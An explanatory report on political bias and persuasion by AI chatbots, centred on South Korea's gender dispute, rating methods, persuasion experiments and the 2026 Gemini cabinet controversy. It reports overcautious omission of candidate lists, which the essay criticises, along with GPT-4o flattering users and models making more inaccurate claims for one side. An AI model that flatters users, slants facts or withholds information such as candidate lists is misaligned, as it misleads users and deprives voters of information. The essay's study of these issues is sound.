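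Some raters may also give dishonest scores to influence a model. Suppose a company plans to adopt whichever answer achieves maximum equal approval, and young women want A to win. B would win if everyone rated honestly. But if the women report 0.40 for A and zero for B, A gets 0.40 from both groups, while B gets zero from women and 0.60 from men. Neither answer then scores higher with both groups, so A wins because it has no gap. Young men could do the same for an answer they liked.

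A campaign like this takes coordination, but if anyone could join the survey, one popular forum post might be enough to organize it. Inviting people at random from a closed panel makes one much harder. Showing each person only one answer per issue, as Stray and colleagues did, also helps, because raters then don't know which other answers it is being compared with.

### Korean speakers abroad

A company in California might find it easier to ask Korean speakers who live nearby. These speakers can spot unnatural Korean and obvious mistakes, but someone who left Seoul in 2010 was not there for Megalia, the Gangnam murder or most of the quarrel over the gender ministry. On many questions, they would be guessing how a 24-year-old in Seoul would react.

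The nearest evidence on such guesses is about party, not emigration. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters to predict what members of other political groups would find offensive. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most when predicting Republicans' reactions, but neither group predicted those reactions well. Republicans were the worst at predicting other groups' reactions. Agreement among emigrants would therefore be weak evidence that they understood either camp in Korea. A study could still include emigrants as a separate group and compare their ratings with residents'.

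### Simulated raters as a substitute

Language models can produce thousands of ratings overnight. A developer could even ask one to answer as a young Korean woman and then as a young Korean man. The main danger is that models agree with one another more than with people. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment, the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, and with people's at 0.26 to 0.51. The models also followed definitions more literally than people did. Changing the definition of gender bias shifted GPT-4o's average rating by almost one point, about three times as much as it shifted people's.

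Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Korean. Their two methods based on prompting language models agreed on 86% of the political comments, and each classified about 83% of comments as offensive. A third method, using classifiers trained on older, human-labelled comments, classified only 62% as offensive. The researchers then used the majority label from all three methods as a proxy for the truth. This has the same weakness as checking one grader model against another.

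Simulating a partisan is harder still. Weerasooriya and colleagues told an early version of ChatGPT to answer as a member of one party and predict what another party would find offensive. Its predictions matched other automated systems' predictions better than people's. Newer models may well do better, but the simulated Korean voters in Kang's study reproduced only about a quarter of the real gap between young men and women in 2022. If simulated raters shrank answer A's gap of 0.40 in the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.10, and a badly lopsided answer would look nearly balanced.

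Researchers should check simulated raters against real ratings that the model has not seen, separately for each group and issue. A high overall correlation isn't enough, because a model can rank answers in the right order and still underestimate how much women's and men's ratings differ. If the simulation passes, researchers could use it to cheaply narrow a hundred draft answers to the best few, which Korean raters would then judge.

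## Experiments on how political answers change users' views

To find out whether an answer changes people's minds about quotas, or about those who disagree with them, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare their views afterwards. Most of these experiments took place in the United States. Ratings, by contrast, measure only what people think of an answer.

### Models that lean without trying to persuade

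*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 695 American voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three models' answers favoured Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the two men before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The conversations raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, compared with another 240 people who only wrote down their political thoughts.

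Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This effect looks much larger than the change in average points because they counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. The change in average points is a better measure of how far people moved.

Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved undecided voters the most, from 50 points for Biden to 57, but moved Trump's supporters the least, from 6.8 to 7.6. Claude 3 moved Trump's supporters from 9.1 to 12.6. Some of Trump's supporters became firmer in their support and complained about the model's bias.

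In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. Their 299 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for feedback on their budget, so the results partly show people taking advice they had requested. Still, participants weren't told that the model was slanted, and those who noticed changed their budgets about as much as those who didn't.

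The same people also discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On the topics that liberals usually support, even the version instructed to be neutral moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. Learning about an unfamiliar policy may be enough to cause this shift, and the experiment can't rule that out because everyone in it had a conversation.

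These models are now old, and a larger experiment that included newer ones found less to worry about. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans for their positions on proposals about guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants first talked to a model about each proposal for three minutes. Some models were told to argue one side. Others were told only to stay on topic, although the researchers had chosen them because their survey answers on that subject leaned one way. The models told to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards it than the others did. The models told only to stay on topic had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

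This is good evidence that a model's survey answers don't predict its influence in conversation, but weaker evidence that a slanted answer is harmless. Only half of the conversations without instructions ended on the side that the model's survey answers favoured, so many of these models may not have leaned much in conversation. Participants could also only support or oppose a proposal, so their answers wouldn't show whether they had become a little less sure.

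The experiment closest to the Korean dispute took place in Britain. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model had instructions to hold one of those two positions, or no instructions about its position. A control group recorded their own views instead. People moved towards whichever position the model was assigned, and they moved further when it was the pro-feminist one. Talking to the model with no assigned position also made people more favourable to feminism.

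A Korean developer therefore can't assume that a model with no instructions about gender wouldn't change users' views. The effect might differ in newer models and in Korea, where many people associate the word "feminism" with Megalia.

GPT-4o also flattered nearly all users or softened its disagreement with them. Frantzi and colleagues found that this affected how users experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect influence, and that includes the mild approval that both sides gave balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study.

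### Models with instructions to persuade

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate persuasion before national elections in three countries. Participants chatted with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual while trying to persuade them to support one of the two main candidates. The table combines figures from Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* and the news report *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Shifts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

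| Election | Participants | Shift among people who opposed the candidate | Effect lost when the model could not cite facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | over 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris, 2.3 towards Trump | not reported |
| Canada, 2025 | over 1,500 | up to 10 | more than half |
| Poland, 2025 | over 2,100 | up to 10 | 78% |

About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

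The experiment differed from ordinary use because the model had information about whom each participant preferred and argued for one candidate throughout. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants also knew it would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them resist, whereas a person who asks an assistant about the gender ministry expects information and may be less guarded. The figures show what a company or government could do with a chatbot if it wanted to, but they don't estimate the effect of default answers.

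The last column of the table is more relevant to default answers. Most of the persuasive effect came from factual claims, so the choice of facts matters even in an answer that contains only facts. Some of the claims were also wrong, and in all three countries models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. A Korean assistant could likewise explain one camp's case less accurately than the other's, even when instructed to treat them equally.

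Warnings may make chatbots less persuasive, depending on their content. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a chatbot persuaded people less after they read that it was politically biased. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated GPT-4o, labelled as either American or Chinese, and it changed their attitudes about equally under both labels. A notice that an assistant leans towards one side on gender policy would probably protect Koreans better than a notice that an American company built it.

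### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Other researchers have tried to reduce hostility between political camps instead of persuading people on an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans for their position on an issue of their choice. Each participant then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured hostility as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points at the start.

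The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them narrowed it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them cooler towards their own side. People's positions on the issue did not change, and they found these conversations less satisfying. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the effects on hostility had disappeared.

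Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had a chatbot speak as a typical member of the other party. Their five American studies included 3,960 people. In one study, Democrats who spent ten minutes asking a simulated Republican about environmental policy rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another, participants chose between talking to a real political opponent and spending three minutes contemplating their own death. Among those who had discussed immigration with a simulated opponent, 67% chose to talk, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

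This warmth also faded quickly. In the final study, of 1,104 Democrats, the effect fell from 0.46 standard deviations immediately after the chat to a statistically insignificant 0.05 a week later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), however, reported reduced polarization that persisted after a month in two American trials, with 811 and 838 people. Chatbots did about as well overall as a written text in those trials, so a conversation may not be necessary.

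The simulated Republican was also a caricature. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7 for concern about buying green products, while the chatbot's answers averaged 3.1. Talking to it still gave Democrats a more accurate picture of Republicans, because the one they started with was even more exaggerated. Somebody who started with an accurate picture could have ended up with a less accurate one. That is a serious risk for a chatbot playing a 24-year-old Korean man, given how poorly the models in Kang's study imitated young voters.

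### Whether reducing hostility is neutral

Reducing hostility is not clearly a benefit, even though people in Kim and colleagues' experiment kept their own positions and Lira Luttges and colleagues corrected false beliefs. Someone who asks whether Korea should abolish the gender ministry has not asked an assistant to improve their feelings about its opponents. People can also have reasons for their hostility. A woman who dislikes a party because it wants to close a ministry she relies on has not necessarily misunderstood anything. Few people would consider it progress if a Korean chatbot narrowed the gap between young women and men by making women think less of other women.

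*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging influence by the process that produces it. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls and the rest about travel. Across the 65 proposals, the conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

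This standard is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. But similar results don't prove a similar process, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. One result also differed. The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Talking to a model may inform people without giving them what they get from meeting political opponents. Applying the standard to Korean quotas would also require a Korean deliberative poll on them.

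A neutral assistant can share a relevant fact even if the fact might soften a young woman's view of young men. But it should play a likeable young man to soften her view only if she asks for that.

### Balance, refusal and the lack of Korean evidence

There seems to be no published experiment comparing how views change in people given a balanced political answer and people given a refusal. The closest is a study by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which some participants talked to a model instructed to present both sides. Their positions afterwards were much like those of people who had no conversation (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference; 90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). The balanced conversations had no detectable effect, but the interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

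Being refused an answer differs from having no conversation. A man who asks about conscription and is refused may look for an answer on a forum where everyone agrees with him, or conclude that the assistant is on the other side. The 2026 experiment on refusals in general measured people's opinions of the AI, so it can't show how refusals affect their political views. Without an experiment that directly compares refusals with answers, a company can't claim that refusing influences people less. Nor can anyone claim that balanced answers leave people better informed than refusals do, because Aldahoul and colleagues recorded people's positions but not their knowledge.

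Balance may also be the wrong choice for a user who wants a challenge. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by using a chatbot that gave both sides, always opposed them or always agreed. Those who faced constant opposition changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. With fewer than 30 people per group on average, the study was too small to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

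There seems to be no experiment on how a neutral assistant affects Korean users. Kim and Lee studied campaign chatbots, apparently in South Korea, and found that people were more willing to vote as the chatbot recommended when it looked more human, but this doesn't show how balanced answers affect users. American results are a poor substitute, since the effect Lin and colleagues measured was about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. The experiments on hostility also rely on party labels, which fit the Korean gender dispute poorly. Nobody yet knows how far a leaning assistant would move young Koreans, or whether it would move women and men by different amounts. The experiments also leave out people who never use the assistant but hear a politician quote it.

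A Korean experiment could randomly assign young women and men to a balanced answer, a refusal or no conversation about quotas. It could then measure their position, their knowledge and where they looked next, and repeat the survey a month later. Suppose the researchers want to detect a shift of two points out of 100, about the size that Potter and colleagues found, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15. The same sample-size formula as for the Korean rating study then gives

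n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 882

people in each group. Three conditions for each sex would take about 5,300 people, and more if the researchers expected some to drop out before the second survey.

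## What has happened in public use

Koreans have argued publicly about chatbots' answers since 2020. The first big argument was about Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which the startup ScatterLab launched that December. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* reports that more than 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks. Users of male-dominated forums swapped guides to getting sexual replies out of it. It expressed dislike of lesbians and pregnant women when asked about them. It also disclosed names and addresses from the private messages that ScatterLab had used to train it. The company suspended the service on 11 January 2021, and the privacy regulator fined it 133 million won that April. Few people would defend Luda's answers, so the case offers little guidance on how chatbots should answer contested questions.

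### A president's screenshot

The argument of October 2026 began with an answer that President Lee Jae-myung liked. Since around the start of the year, Lee had been bringing more agency heads into cabinet meetings. On 2 October the government replaced the old Prosecutors' Office with two new bodies, the Prosecution Service and the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. The new agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a cabinet meeting on 20 October with the acting heads of the Prosecution Service and the police, the news site iNews24 reported. Opposition politicians objected that these agencies might have to investigate the president or his ministers.

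Lee replied on X the next morning with a post headed "I asked Gemini". Gemini's answer, which the news site Insight quotes at length, dismissed the view that the chiefs should stay away as "sophistry" that denied the president's legal powers. It called keeping them out a dangerous idea that would put investigators and prosecutors in a sanctuary beyond democratic control. In a second post, Lee promised not to direct individual investigations.

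Opposition politicians then went to Gemini themselves. Na Kyung-won of the People Power Party shared its answer that presidential supervision could threaten the neutrality of investigations. She accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question" (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). On 22 October her colleague Kim Jae-won played Gemini's voice at a party meeting, and the newspaper 서울신문 reported its answer that AI could not govern in a president's place. Another colleague, Yoon Sang-hyun, cited Gemini at a parliamentary audit. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, changed the subject to Lee's criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office. Lee Jun-seok asked why the country shouldn't just replace the president with Gemini.

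Lee's office answered that he had only checked legal facts. 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*, adds that Lee had already made the same argument at a cabinet meeting on 13 October. So he probably didn't get the policy from Gemini, and was citing its answer to support a policy he already had. Gemini was an odd source to cite, because in April Lee had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it sometimes gives answers that miss the question, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Chosun Ilbo* report.

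### What each of them asked

None of the main reports seems to quote Lee's exact question. *Chosun Ilbo* paraphrased it as whether the two chiefs could attend, then asked Gemini its own question. The table compares the public parts of the exchanges.

| Who asked | Question, as reported | Answer, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung | Whether the chiefs can attend | The argument against it is "sophistry" |
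| *Chosun Ilbo* | Whether it is right to have them attend | It is uncommon, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| Kim Jae-won | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in neutral investigations | It could make investigators seem less independent |
| Yoon Sang-hyun | About the new agency chief's participation | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Na Kyung-won | Not reported | Presidential supervision could threaten neutrality |
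| Jang Dong-hyeok | What should happen to Lee's trials | They should of course resume |

Kim named a risk and asked whether it existed. Almost any contact between a president and an investigator could undermine somebody's confidence, so an honest answer would nearly always be yes. Asking whether the chiefs can attend is more likely to produce a list of legal provisions. This difference in wording explains much of why one answer was about statutes and another about trust.

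It doesn't explain the word "sophistry". A plain legal question gives a chatbot no reason to insult the other side. The tone of the answer Lee got suggests, though this is a guess, that he or someone on his staff had pasted in the critics' argument and asked for a rebuttal. Charged prompts did bring out more bias in OpenAI's own test. Critics in the *Chosun Ilbo* report also pointed out that chatbots tend to tailor answers to their users, so Gemini may instead have adapted to earlier conversations on the same account. Or Lee may just have got a harsher answer than most people would have got to the same question.

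The answers to Lee and to *Chosun Ilbo* also seem to conflict on a fact. One treated the chiefs' attendance as provided for by law, while the other said that in principle they are not attendees. Both could be partly right if the chiefs have no regular place at the meeting but the government may invite them. A question's wording can reasonably change which considerations an answer covers, but it shouldn't change what the answer says about who is entitled to attend.

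Nobody outside these politicians' offices knows how many times they asked, either. If a single answer has a chance *p* of supporting a politician's view, the chance of getting at least one supportive answer in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is only 0.1, the chance of getting the answer at least once in 20 attempts is about 0.88. There is no evidence that Lee or anyone else kept trying until they got the answer they wanted. But a published screenshot can prove only that Gemini can produce an answer, and is very weak evidence of how often it does. To find out, somebody would have to send Gemini each question from the table perhaps 50 times from new accounts, on the same day, and publish every reply.

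### The law and public trust

뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) lists the provisions that Lee's post cited. Article 66 of the Constitution gives executive power to a government headed by the president, and Article 11 of the Government Organization Act lets the president supervise its agencies. According to the post, Article 12 of that act lets heads of important agencies attend cabinet meetings and speak about their work if the prime minister designates them. If the post described these provisions correctly, the chiefs' attendance is lawful.

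The prosecutor general and the police chief are allowed to attend cabinet meetings but don't have to, so it doesn't follow that objecting to their attendance is unconstitutional. According to 观察者网, no prosecutor general attended a cabinet meeting for 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs attended only three times. If keeping these officials away violated the Constitution, every government in that period broke it. *李대통령 '제미나이' 인용 SNS에…유승민 "정상 아니다"* (이, 2026) reported that Yoo Seong-min, a former People Power Party lawmaker, said even the military dictatorships had kept them out.

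Lee's office was right that anyone can look up the articles, but the answer was worth posting because it also judged whether an opponent's argument was sophistry, which can't be checked that way. *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) describes a related criticism, that the president had cited a private company's chatbot as his authority when the matter called for a formal legal review.

Trust depends on whether an investigator who regularly sits in front of the president will still be willing to investigate him. Lee Ki-in, leader of the Reform Party, argued in iNews24 that officials whom the president might scold on camera would learn to consider his reaction before the law. The president replied that excluding them from public meetings would not make them neutral. He has a point, since a president could pressure an investigator by telephone, but the public may still judge by what it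 sees.

A civic group friendly to the ruling party put the distinction better than Gemini did. It accepted that the president has authority over these agencies but said this does not justify seating investigators and prosecutors in the cabinet room. The group's criticism also shows that this dispute is not simply between the two big parties.

The same confusion could easily arise among Koreans over conscription. A defender of the present system could post an AI answer confirming that the male-only draft is lawful, while an angry conscript could post one confirming that many young men find it unfair. Each could present the answer as proof that AI was on their side.

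### A better first answer

Lee's question, as *Chosun Ilbo* described it, needed an answer to the legal part and an explanation of why the legal part doesn't end the argument. Here is a constructed example:

> Yes, they can attend if the government designates them, but the law does not require it. The president supervises both agencies, but for 25 years prosecutors general stayed away from cabinet meetings to protect the independence of investigations. Supporters of the change say that these chiefs are like other agency heads, and that a formal meeting is more transparent than private contact. Critics say that the agencies may have to investigate the president or his ministers, and that regular meetings could make them hesitate or appear to. The president has promised not to direct individual cases. The law does not settle whether that promise is enough, which depends on how much you trust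 it.

An assistant should also link to the provisions so readers can check who may attend. Critics might still object that the answer starts with "yes", and supporters might object that it spends more words on the risk than on the law. Only ratings from both groups could show whether they found it fair.

No wording can stop people from cropping an answer. Lee could have posted only the first sentence, and Kim Jae-won only the one about critics. But others who asked the same question would probably have seen the part left out and could have posted it. With Lee's actual answer, there was no omitted part for them to post.

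### A newspaper's test of five chatbots

Gemini had done well on this point a few months earlier, in June 2026, when The Washington Post put 20 sensitive questions to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini. Only Gemini reflected both sides' positions, according to 서울신문's *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’* (2026). Americans who rated models' answers in 2025 had also found no noticeable lean in Gemini's.

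Those results are compatible with the answer Lee posted. Even if all 20 of Gemini's answers in the newspaper's test had been balanced, the true rate of unbalanced answers could still be as high as about 14%. That estimate assumes the 20 questions were a random sample of what people ask, but the newspaper chose them and also imposed the 30-word limit. A test like this can reveal a strong lean on the questions it includes, but it can't show how a chatbot will answer when a Korean president asks, in Korean, about his own cabinet.

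### Making models choose a candidate

In a larger American study, a research studio for conversational AI led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh asked two models whom to vote for in about 500 races for the House, the Senate and state governorships in the November 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races. These figures come from ZDNet Korea's *미국 중간선거, AI에 물었더니…그록 92% 공화당, GPT 97% 민주당 선택* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report of the results.

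The ordinary apps declined to recommend a candidate, so the researchers got these answers through the interface that companies use to build products on a model. They switched on web search and told each model to pick one candidate and not to hedge. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that people don't normally use ChatGPT this way. That is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, especially as Anthropic found that Americans rarely ask Claude for voting advice, but a weaker one of the underlying model, because a newspaper or campaign group that built an election chatbot would use the same interface.

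The two models also used different sources and focused on different issues. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and conservative Christian voter guides in 39%, and it mostly searched for immigration, taxes and crime. GPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and concentrated on health care and abortion. If a model investigates only the issues one party prefers to talk about, that selection strongly favours the party's candidate even before the model compares anyone's record.

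When the researchers switched off web search and repeated 30 of the races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 (80%), while Grok declined to answer in 27. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model and that Grok's depends on its searches and sources. This explanation fits Grok well but may be slightly too simple for GPT. Even allowing for the small sample, GPT's true rate without search is probably below 97%, so searching made its preference stronger unless those 30 races were unusual.

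Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of extra text that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Parikh suspects that this text contains hidden instructions. If so, outside audits of Grok test the model and those instructions together.

According to a note in ZDNet Korea's article, its writers used Claude and ChatGPT to produce it. Koreans who never use a chatbot may therefore still read political news written with the help of one.

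### What caution costs voters

In August 2026, an audit by the American nonprofit States United found that chatbots were making fewer errors about elections but often left out lists of candidates. Such omissions seem to be a common side effect of caution, and they are much harder to defend than declining to choose a candidate.

Those two findings may be connected, because an assistant that doesn't name candidates can't name the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one assistant answers all of 100 questions about who is standing for election and gets 10 wrong. A more cautious assistant answers 50, gets 3 wrong and sends everyone else to an official website. Auditors who counted only errors would rate the cautious assistant higher, even though it gave 47 people a correct list of candidates and the other assistant gave one to 90.

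Some voters will follow the link and lose only a minute. Others will vote based on what they already know, which favours famous candidates and large parties. In South Korea, leaving out the list of candidates would do little harm to the People Power Party or the Democratic Party, but it could hurt an unknown newcomer in a local race. The omission looks neutral because the assistant treats all the candidates alike, but some depend on the list more than others.

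An assistant may name the wrong candidates, because candidates withdraw and a model's training may have ended before anyone registered. It can deal with this by searching the election commission's list, naming every candidate in the official order and giving the date of the list. Auditors could encourage this by reporting the share of voters' questions that each assistant answered correctly and completely, alongside its error rate. It would be sensible to test South Korea's planned state-backed chatbot this way too, because a government has an interest in which of its opponents voters hear about.
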